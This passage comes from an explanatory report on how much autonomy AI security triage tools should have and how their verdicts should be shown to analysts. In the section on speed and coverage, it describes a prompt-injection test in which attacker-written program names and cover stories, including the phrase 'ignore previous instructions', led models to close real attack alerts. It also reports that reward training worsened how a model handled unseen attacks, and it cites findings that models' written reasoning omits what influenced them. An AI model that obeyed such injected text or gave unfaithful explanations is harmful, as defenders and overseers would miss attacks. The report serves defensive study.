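Some of these placements don't follow from the framework's criteria. Isolating an infected machine is usually urgent and easy to reverse, so the criteria suggest "execute and inform", but the table puts it under human approval. Interviewees may have been thinking of major incidents, where isolation could cut off many machines at once. Assigning user privileges appears under full automation, although one wrong assignment could give an intruder access to the whole network. The table shows what these interviewees would accept,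 so a team shouldn't copy its settings from it.

Roch and colleagues report that interviewees seemed to have difficulty understanding the veto level or applying it to tasks, and storage management is its only example. This may be partly because of the wording. In the description on which the interviews were based, the system selects the best option and executes it, while the operator "can correct and veto", so it is unclear whether the veto comes before or after the action. A veto is also risky for actions that are hard to reverse, because the system goes ahead if nobody is watching. For permanent actions, requiring approval seems better unless the delay would itself do permanent harm.

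Of the study's 27 interviewees, the researchers classed 25 as managers and only one as working in operations. Nearly all the organizations were Swiss. Few interviewees had worked with such tools day to day, so most of the uses they discussed were hypothetical. The study therefore shows what managers expected to allow about three years ago, not how those choices would have worked out.

### One level per action

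A single level of automation rarely fits a whole product, because each stage of the work can have its own level. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Pilots could switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on separately, in combinations that did not fit a single scale, and several airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

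In a security tool, the harm a mistake can do also differs between actions. The levels of autonomy are still a useful vocabulary if a team assigns them to single actions on particular kinds of machine, such as "isolate an office laptop" or "isolate a payment server".

### A rule for acting without approval

The framework names the things to weigh but not how much weight to give them. For a single action, a short calculation can do that. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is a real attack. Let *L* be the loss that the team avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *W* the cost of acting when the alert is false. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real, so it costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *W* if the alert is false, or (1 − *p*)*W* on average. The system should therefore act without approval when

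$$pL > (1-p)W, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad p > \frac{W}{L+W}$$

The cost of a wrong decision differs between the accountant's laptop and a server that processes customers' payments. All the dollar figures are invented. Isolating the laptop by mistake costs $500 of the accountant's time, while leaving an intruder on it until someone responds costs $20,000. Isolating the server by mistake stops all payments and costs $200,000, while leaving a thief on it costs $300,000. The values of *p* come from the earlier example of alert triage, in which 9 of 108 warnings were real on an ordinary day and 90 of 180 were real during a large intrusion.

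| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by acting at once (*L*) | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful action (*W*) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Act without approval if *p* is above | 2.4% | 40% |
| Ordinary day (*p* = 8.3%) | Act | Ask |
| Large intrusion (*p* = 50%) | Act | Act |

The system should isolate laptops on its own even though eleven of its twelve warnings are false, because a wrongful isolation does so little harm here that even a poor warning is reason enough to isolate a laptop. High autonomy therefore does not require high trust. An analyst can correctly believe that a warning is probably false and still be right to let the system act on it.

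Trust should track *p* for this kind of alert under present conditions. How closely it must do so depends on the action. For the laptop, any value of *p* from 3% up gives the same answer, so a rough estimate is enough. For the server, a team that believes *p* is 50% when it is really 30% will shut down payments when it should have asked.

The other two quantities also change. *L*, the loss from waiting, depends on how quickly a person would respond. If an analyst always answered within two minutes, *L* might fall to $1,000 for the laptop, and the threshold would rise from 2.4% to 33%. The same team could reasonably have the system ask for approval during the day and act on its own at night.

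*W* can grow with use. On the ordinary day in the example, if all 108 warnings concerned laptops, the system would isolate 99 of them by mistake. At $500 each, those mistakes would cost $49,500, still less than the $180,000 the system would save. In practice, 99 angry employees a day would soon demand exemptions, and each mistake would cost far more than $500. An attacker who worked out what triggers an isolation could also set it off on purpose to disrupt the business. A daily cap on automatic isolations would limit both problems.

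The rule also depends on the reviewer judging the alert correctly. If analysts approve nearly everything they see, asking for their approval takes time and prevents few mistakes.

### Where the probability comes from

The system's own confidence score may not be a probability, so it may not be usable as *p*. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, modeled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Software combined weak signs of attack into a risk score for each person, device or service, and language models then judged the resulting alerts.

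Canale checked the scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One method of combining the signs scored 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%, and another scored 0.10. Both methods were useful for ranking alerts. Some small language models that Canale trained output 90% confidence with every answer, because every example in their training data did. A team is therefore safer calculating *p* from its own records, as the share of past alerts of that type and score that turned out to be attacks.

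Training can also set the penalties for a system's mistakes, and the team that uses the system may never see them. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts using a points system. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing earns an average of 1 − 2*p* points and sending earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. Few security teams would knowingly close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

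Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the training run. Canale suggests the points system as a possible explanation but did not prove it, and a fivefold increase in the penalty for closing an attack had mixed results. Still, a buyer has good reason to ask a vendor how large the penalty for a missed attack was in training compared with the penalty for a wasted review.

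### Speed and coverage

Canale also simulated what happens when the system responds to attacks by itself. The detection software had found only 39 of the 73 attacks in the run, so responding to its alerts could have stopped at most 39.

Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that depended on working hours. Under the other, a language model classified each alert first. If it classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, the software immediately isolated the affected device or account. If it classified the alert as benign, the software closed it. All other alerts went to a person.

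| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was faster because the attacks that the model recognized did not wait in a queue. It stopped fewer attacks because the model could also close alerts. When Canale had language models judge every alert from this run, their "benign" verdicts left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks, depending on the model, with no open alert, so nobody saw them. That is about the size of the gap between 32 and 17.

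A team can grant permission to isolate devices and permission to close alerts separately. If the model could isolate devices but had to pass everything else to a person, it would probably keep most of the speed and miss far fewer attacks. People would have to do many more than six reviews a day. Canale did not test that arrangement but did test a limit on closing alerts. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Over three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Google's Gemini 4 model missed none of the 25 that depended on its decision. In three new runs, it missed 4 of 23.

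If a system may close alerts on its own, attackers have a reason to trick it into closing theirs. In another of Canale's experiments, a simulated attacker wrote text into fields that a real one could control, such as a program's name or the stated reason for an emergency login. Direct orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Cover stories worked more often. One was a program name claiming that engineers had authorized the program for an urgent fix. Excluding attacks that a smaller Gemini model closed even without the added text, the attacker got it to close 22% on the first try and 56% within eight tries. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one try and did not rise in the next three.

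The automatic policy made 16 isolations a day, two of them wrongful. One kind of mistake was cutting off an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 80% still left 1.3 wrongful isolations out of 14 a day.

The share of wrongful actions, two in 16, was low partly because the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and ordinary activity stayed the same, the system would still make two wrongful isolations a day but only about one correct isolation a week, so *p* would fall from 88% to about 7%. By the rule above, that would still justify isolating the laptop but not the payment server.

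The speeds of the two policies are also hard to compare because the medians cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 that the automatic policy contained may have been the easier ones. Canale gave the simulated reviewer a delay but describes no error rate. A real analyst with 76 alerts to review in a day would miss some attacks and wrongly isolate some machines, so the human policy probably looks better here than it would in practice.

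### What more autonomy does to people

The calculation so far does not account for the out-of-the-loop problem. More automation helps while it works, but this problem leaves people in a worse position when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The experiments compared higher and lower degrees of automation in tasks such as controlling an industrial process. With more automation, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people's workload fell. But people were less aware of what was going on, and they did worse when the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the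 degree of automation and performance was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure.

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. Among the experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. In a SOC, the equivalent change would be from a tool that ranks alerts to one that recommends isolating a laptop. If the finding holds there, people's skills may start to suffer once the tool recommends actions, well before the team removes the approval step.

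Researchers disagree about whether the theory holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. The one with air traffic controllers found no effect on any measure, and the one with airline pilots measured only routine performance. The other two, with military personnel, did not support the theory either.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with varying amounts of automation. The crews were more aware of the situation when they had more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

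Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automation guiding the crews kept working, so it's no surprise that the automation didn't hurt them. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings were important, when they should have asked what the readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect an effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

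The point about the valve matters most for security, because a SOC needs to know what happens when the AI itself is wrong, for example when it closes an alert about a real intrusion. The nuclear study did not examine that kind of failure. But experienced analysts have more in common with nuclear operators than with students who learned a task that afternoon. Neither side has tested security teams. Until someone does, it seems prudent to assume that analysts who rarely investigate alerts will get worse at it, and to treat that as a drawback of autonomy that the formula leaves out.

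### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot finds and classifies objects in the air and can fire either with an operator's approval or automatically.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was probably not working, and the battery lacked the full communications gear that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and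 trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The investigators thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

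The low base rate of enemy missiles helps explain both accidents. In its 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 allied flights. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, when most fast-moving threats on the screen would be real. In Iraq, nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even if the system rarely misclassified aircraft, it could show as many false threats as real ones. The operators' level of trust might have been appropriate during a heavy missile attack, but it was too high for the conditions in Iraq.

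The Tornado's destruction also shows how little a formal approval step can guarantee. A person decided to fire, but with a minute to act, little independent information and training that encouraged trust in the system, that person had few ways to catch its mistake. Ten days later, the order to ready the launchers worked as an approval that nobody had meant to give. In both cases, people had less control than the formal arrangement implied. A security team should therefore check what an analyst could find out before the time to approve or veto runs out, and which routine commands would release actions that the system has been holding back.

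### What security teams now allow

Recent surveys suggest that many security teams use AI but hesitate to let it act alone. Companies that sell to security teams paid for at least two of the three surveys below, so the figures warrant some caution.

*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports an October survey by Flashpoint, which sells information about threats. A quarter of security teams were using AI agents for defense, another 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within two years, and 20% had no plans. "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow," one respondent said. The findings suit Flashpoint, which sells a product that supports human judgment and competes with makers of AI agents for the same budgets.

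A November survey by Dropzone AI had more positive results. Kelly (2026) reports in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that 39% of respondents had AI in full production for work such as responding to incidents, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells AI that investigates alerts, so it benefits if buyers think their competitors already have such AI. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because they asked about different things. A team could use AI in production every day without having an agent that takes action.

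Dropzone's respondents also said that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organizations fully investigate every one. The 55% figure helps Dropzone's sales pitch, but if it is even roughly right, the alternative to an automatic response for more than half of alerts is no response, rather than a person responding in half an hour. That makes the rule's *L* much larger for those alerts.

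The clearest figure on approval comes from outside security. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, describes a survey about running companies' computer systems in general. Ninety percent of companies wanted to move toward autonomous operations within two years, but 77% said their organization hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. Just over half of respondents said they lacked enough oversight of how well their AI agents perform. Those companies have good reason to hesitate, since they can't estimate *p*. The article does not name the survey's sponsor, so readers can't judge whether the sponsor stood to gain from the results.

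None of the three surveys shows how many teams allow each specific action without approval. Flashpoint comes closest, with a list of what agents do at companies that use or are piloting them. The list includes finding information, ranking alerts, blocking internet addresses and updating blocklists. The last two are quick and usually easy to undo, much like the firewall changes that Swiss managers had been willing to hand over three years earlier.

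## Deciding what the system shows its users

An analyst who has to approve or veto an action can judge it only from what is on the screen and what they have time to look up. In the earlier alert about the accountant's laptop, someone logged in from outside the company at 2:11 a.m. The company's own password manager started at 2:13 and read every stored password at 2:14. The system judges this harmless, but an intruder is actually using the legitimate program to steal the passwords. The table shows seven ways designers could present the system's verdict, using invented details.

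| Display | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Harmless |
| Confidence figure | Harmless, 97% |
| Evidence | 2:11 remote login from a new address; 2:13 password manager starts, signature valid; 2:14 it reads all stored passwords |
| Feature weights | Chance of attack: average alert 1%, remote login +14, late hour +5, valid signature −10, known program −7, total 3% |
| Counterfactual | This would be an attack if the program had no valid signature |
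| Written rationale | The company's password manager was making its nightly backup. Its signature is valid, so no action is needed |
| Warning about known errors | This system misses one attack in ten, most often when intruders use legitimate programs |

### What each display offers

If the system shows only its verdict, the analyst can read it quickly but can't check the reasoning behind it. They can either accept the verdict based on the system's record or investigate the alert from scratch.

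Confidence figures are easy to misread. "Harmless, 97%" sounds reassuring, but it means a 3% chance of an attack. That is about 27 times the usual risk on the ordinary day in the earlier example, when only one "harmless" verdict in 892 was wrong. It is also above the 2.4% at which, with the invented costs used earlier, the system should isolate the laptop without waiting for anyone. Few analysts will work that out during a night shift. "Three in 100 alerts like this are attacks, far more than usual" would be clearer, provided that the figure is accurate.

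In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, people investigated alerts in a simulated security operations center with an AI triage tool. How often the tool displayed high confidence and how it phrased its explanations pushed them toward relying on it too much or staying skeptical of it.

Evidence lets the analyst reach their own verdict. Here the 2:11 login is the key fact, and anyone who reads the records will see it. But reading them takes time, and a real alert may have hundreds, so somebody, usually the system, has to pick which to display. Analysts do want this material. *Survey Perspective* (2025), a study of how analysts handle AI-generated alerts, lists missing context and false positives among their frustrations.

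Feature weights show how much each fact moved the system's score. SHAP, a widely used method, splits a score into parts that add up:

$$\text{score} = \text{average score} + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$$

The laptop's score is 1 + 14 + 5 − 10 − 7 = 3. Each weight is the change that a feature makes to the score, averaged over all the orders in which the method could add the features. The analyst can see that the remote login raised the score and that the signature and the familiar program together lowered it by more. The analyst has to judge from their own knowledge whether they should have, because a valid signature proves little when the intruder is running the company's own software.

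A counterfactual describes a change that would reverse the verdict. It directly shows what would happen to this verdict if the signature were missing, which feature weights don't because they are averages. It also prompts users to consider whether an intruder could have met the condition, which is a useful question in security work. Here, an intruder easily could have. But several counterfactuals can be true of one alert, and a designer who displays the one about the signature draws attention away from the login.

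The written rationale is the easiest to read and here the most misleading. Its claim about the signature is true, but the nightly backup is the language model's guess based on the late hour, and the wording doesn't distinguish the guess from the fact. The problem is the unmarked guess, not the quality of the writing. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) found that warnings about phishing links written by two language models could be as effective as those written by people.

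A warning about known errors describes the system in general and leaves the analyst to judge each alert. Such a warning is easy to add, but designers can choose among several true statements about the system's accuracy. "Misses one attack in ten" and "right on 891 of the 892 alerts it called harmless" describe the same system on the same day, but they leave very different impressions.

### What explanations did for people who know security

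The most relevant experiment on explanations in security comes from the Zurich researchers who interviewed security managers about autonomy (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, USENIX Security 2026). In it, 139 people with security knowledge worked with an AI system on blocking malicious domains, the internet names that attackers use for fake websites or for controlling infected machines. The researchers compared separate groups to see what explanations changed.

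Participants who worked with the explanations reported lower trust and did not perform better. They did not find the task more demanding, so the extra information did not seem to overload them.

Participants' comments suggest why trust was lower. People with security knowledge applied their own criteria to the domains, and seeing where the AI drew its boundaries may have made the decision look more ambiguous. For example, an analyst who judges a domain by how recently it was registered may start to doubt the system's method after learning that the system relied mostly on spelling, even if the verdict is right.

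If lower trust had corrected earlier overtrust, one would expect these participants to catch more of the system's mistakes and perform better, but their performance did not improve. The average could also stay the same if explanations led people to reject more of the wrong verdicts and more of the right ones, because the two effects could cancel out. A team that repeats this test on its own analysts should therefore calculate both RAIR, the rate at which people switch to correct advice, and RSR, the rate at which they reject wrong advice.

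The fall in trust goes against the general trend. A meta-analysis of 90 studies from many fields found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. In a typical study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians saw predictions explained with feature weights, counterfactuals or rules, and rated whether each explanation had increased their trust on a five-point scale centered on zero. Feature weights scored 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30.

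Part of the difference may come from how studies measure trust. Asking people whether an explanation increased their trust invites them to say yes, a problem studies can avoid by comparing the trust of people who had explanations with that of people who didn't. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covered 20 papers on explainability and found that the effects on trust varied, with some studies reporting no improvement. A buyer shouldn't count on explanations to make skeptical analysts accept a tool.

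The Zurich result on performance is close to the norm. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 4,589 participants. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but the explanations added only a small gain over the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

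*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* suggests one reason why showing explanations has so little effect. In this experiment, 200 people sorted items by price with AI help, and some also saw feature weights. The weights directly reduced the number of times consulting the AI made a decision worse. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, and both changes made harmful consultations more common. If this happens in a SOC, an explanation can help an analyst examine one alert while making them feel that examining alerts is the system's job.

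### Comparing explanation styles

Haag's finding that the type of explanation doesn't matter much is an average over many tasks, so one style could still suit alert triage best. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, with help from an AI "copilot". The confidence style used bars and shading. The rationale style gave an explanation two or three sentences long. The counterfactual style had sliders that let people change a detail of the alert and see how the AI's decision changed. The combined style showed a confidence bar and gave a rationale on request.

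| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First judgment changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined style seems to have worked best, though its lead over the counterfactual in accuracy was small enough to be chance. Counterfactuals took the most effort, with people spending 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting them. One senior analyst explained their appeal: "counterfactuals tell me how much I should care." The written rationales were quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, and several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose.

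These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. With 24 people and four alerts each, every column is based on 96 decisions, so the gap between 82% and 65% is about 17 decisions. Nobody saw a verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four styles is better than none. Rajhans labels the trust row "trust calibration", but the numbers come from an ordinary trust questionnaire, which can't measure calibration.

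More seriously, Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, or separate people's decisions on its right and wrong verdicts. If the AI was nearly always right, a display style that only made people more willing to agree with it would raise both accuracy and trust, which is the pattern in the table. The workload figures count somewhat against this explanation, since people who only wanted to agree would not have needed to work harder. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the study's recommendations preliminary. The combined display is a reasonable one for a team to test first.

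### When what the system shows is wrong

An explanation can contain its own errors. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), Saka, Vakali and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh asked 489 people online to pick out phishing emails with and without guidance. One group got generic tips like those on company posters, another got accurate advice about features of the particular email, and a third got similar advice with occasional mistakes like those an AI system might make.

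Advice about the particular email helped more than generic tips did, but when it contained mistakes, it could mislead people and make them less accurate. Both results occur because specific advice makes claims about the email. "The sender's address is genuine" saves the reader a check, but if it is false, the reader skips the one check that would have exposed the attack. A generic tip such as "Check the sender's address" can't be wrong about the email because it makes no claim about it. Measuring the harm that a wrong verdict does by itself requires a separate test with planted errors.

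If a system will sometimes be wrong, the obvious remedy is to warn its users. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by deciding whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. Above each of 60 pictures, a label gave an AI's recommendation. The recommendation was wrong for 10 pictures, all with a 60 to 40 split in the same direction. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

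In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate averages over two versions of the task.

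| Experiment | What participants read | Mistakes with AI | Mistakes after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

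In the first two experiments, people who read about the risk of error followed less of the bad advice. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group's advantage over the group given no figure was clear only in the second half of the assisted phase, as the group given no figure followed the AI more and more. The warnings did not seem to make people worse on pictures where the AI was right, which suggests that people became more discerning rather than just rejecting more advice.

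Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasize the error rate over the accuracy rate. Their data support this only weakly. The "20% wrong" group made fewer mistakes than the "80% correct" group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The first experiment does support giving people an error rate rather than nothing.

In the third experiment, the general warning made no measurable difference while the AI was on. The warned and unwarned groups both made about eight times as many mistakes on these pictures as people who worked alone. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the warning helped even then.

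Most of the assisted participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and those who did estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed wrong advice, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did. Users can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations are wrong.

That is a reason to tell users where a system fails as well as how often. The fictitious AI made all its mistakes on one kind of picture, so participants warned about that kind would have known exactly when to look harder. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning. A SOC could similarly attach "this system often misses intruders who use legitimate programs" to the alerts it applies to. Analysts are more likely to act on the warning there than in a notice that appears on every screen.

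### Whether explanations let people catch errors

The main argument for explanations is that a person who can see why a system reached a verdict can tell when it is wrong. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the verdict, and if the analyst reads it and can check it.

Language models often leave out what influenced their answers when they explain their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both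 models are nearly two years old, and the rates for current ones may differ. A buyer can still try a similar test by changing one detail of an alert and, if the verdict changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

For the laptop, an unfaithful rationale might cite the valid signature when the program's name led to the verdict. Hostile input can influence the explanation as well as the verdict. Feature weights are less exposed to this kind of failure because software calculates them from the model's outputs, rather than relying on an explanation the model generates, though the calculation is usually approximate.

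How much faithfulness matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst deciding whether this alert is an attack needs true and relevant facts, so the record of the 2:11 login is useful even if the system ignored it. They need to know what the system relied on if they are judging whether it will handle the next hundred alerts of this kind properly, and a plausible but unfaithful rationale would mislead them. An engineer who tunes the system therefore needs faithful explanations more than the analyst on shift does.

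It matters whether users can check an explanation. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research in which the benefit of explanations depended largely on whether people could use them to verify the AI's output, and other research in which explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. An analyst can verify "this was the nightly backup" in a minute by looking at the backup schedule, but "this is consistent with normal use" gives them nothing to look up. Feature weights are only partly checkable, because the analyst can confirm that there was a remote login but not that it deserves a weight of +14.

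Users may also not look closely at what the system shows them. In Rajhans's experiment, 42% of participants said they "glanced but rarely inspected details" when they had only confidence displays. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at whether they were accurate or logical.

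Showing analysts the evidence behind an AI system's verdict may not correct overtrust, because those who trust the system too much may be the least likely to look at it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI system that supplied a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanation more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The correlations are weak, with trust accounting for only 7% to 8% of the variation in each case.

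One way to make people look is cognitive forcing, described earlier, in which they commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared this with showing the AI's suggestion immediately but found no evidence that deciding first reduced overreliance. Cognitive forcing may help on some tasks and not on others, so a team shouldn't assume that the extra step is worth the time.

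Because all the conditions have to hold, small failures compound quickly. Suppose that the explanation contains a visible sign of the mistake for 60% of wrong verdicts, that analysts have the means and time to check half of those signs, and that they read carefully enough to notice 40% of the time. If these are independent, analysts catch 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, of the system's mistakes. Doubling how often they read carefully or making every sign checkable would double that figure, but a more eloquent rationale would not change it.

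### Showing what an agent is doing

The displays so far explain a verdict at one moment. An AI agent that spends twenty minutes investigating and containing an attack gives people more to keep track of. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model to organize that information. They based its three levels of information on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is happening, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. Suppose the agent has now spotted the intruder on the accountant's laptop.

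| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, status, plan and current actions | Isolating the laptop; then resetting the accountant's passwords |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it is working under | A remote login came just before the program read the passwords; policy allows isolation of office laptops |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The accountant will be offline until morning; the intruder may already have copied some passwords |

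None of the seven displays above corresponds to Level 3, which may be the most useful for someone who has to approve an action. The analyst may agree that the laptop is infected but still want to wait, because they read the agent's prediction and remember that the accountant is running the payroll tonight.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016, in a simulation where people directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a backup plan, and the person chose between them. The plan it ranked best was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the agent had not taken into account outside information such as the commander's intent. Each participant worked with level 1 alone, with levels 1 and 2, and with all three levels.

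People made better choices as the agent showed them more information. They also trusted it more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response time did not increase.

This result is much better for transparency than the one from the domain-blocking experiment in Zurich, perhaps because Mercado's participants knew things that the agent had overlooked. Once the display showed the agent's assumptions, they could compare these with what they knew and find the conflict. People judging a suspicious domain may have had nothing so definite to compare the AI's reasons with. If that is right, explanations should help most in a SOC when analysts know something about the business that the system doesn't, such as that an engineer is logging in at odd hours to work on an incident. Nobody seems to have tested this in security.

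The experiment was also limited to a handful of missions, and people didn't face a queue of hundreds of alerts. Trust rose even though the agent's first choice was wrong more than a third of the time, so the improvement in people's choices is better evidence of a benefit than the rise in trust is. The agent only made recommendations, so the results don't show how much information people need when it can act by itself. Other experiments have varied the agent's autonomy.

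### Laying out the screen

Including all seven displays could burden users. In studies covered by *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, showing several types of explanation at once increased mental load, and explanations sometimes slowed people down. Rajhans recommends first showing a summary that users can read at a glance, letting them open further detail, and keeping separate places for what the system concluded, why, and what would change that conclusion.

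A hurried or trusting analyst will read only the top layer, so that layer should contain the strongest fact against the verdict. For the laptop, it might be "Harmless, but 3 in 100 alerts like this are attacks. Remote login from a new address three minutes earlier." Rajhans suggested, but did not test, a similar message, "80% likelihood of threat, but no prior lateral movement detected" (lateral movement is an intruder's spread from one machine to others). The drawback is that analysts will investigate more harmless alerts. A team could limit this by showing contrary evidence only where the chance of an attack is well above the usual 1 in 892.

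If the system writes rationales, it should link each claim to the record that supports it and leave out any claim without one. The laptop's rationale would then omit the nightly backup, because no entry in the backup schedule matches it. The links make each statement quick to check, though they don't make the rationale faithful to the system's reasoning.

Rajhans also suggests varying the display by experience, showing junior analysts written rationales first and senior analysts confidence figures with counterfactuals. The advice for juniors is odd because novices in the same experiment were the ones who accepted rationales too readily. Showing juniors the records first would suit them better and give them practice in investigating alerts.

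Before choosing a layout, a team should compare it with a screen that shows only the verdict, using the measures of reliance described earlier and a log of which parts of the screen analysts open. If hardly anyone opens the counterfactual, the team can remove it. If analysts open the records and still accept the wrong verdicts, they may be looking at the wrong records, or they may not know what an intruder's login looks like, which a different screen won't fix.

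## Matching what is shown to how much the system does

Transparency might affect trust differently depending on how much the system does by itself, because the analyst needs different information. If the system recommends isolating a laptop, the analyst needs to know whether the laptop is infected. If the system has already isolated it, the analyst also needs to know what changed and how to reverse it.

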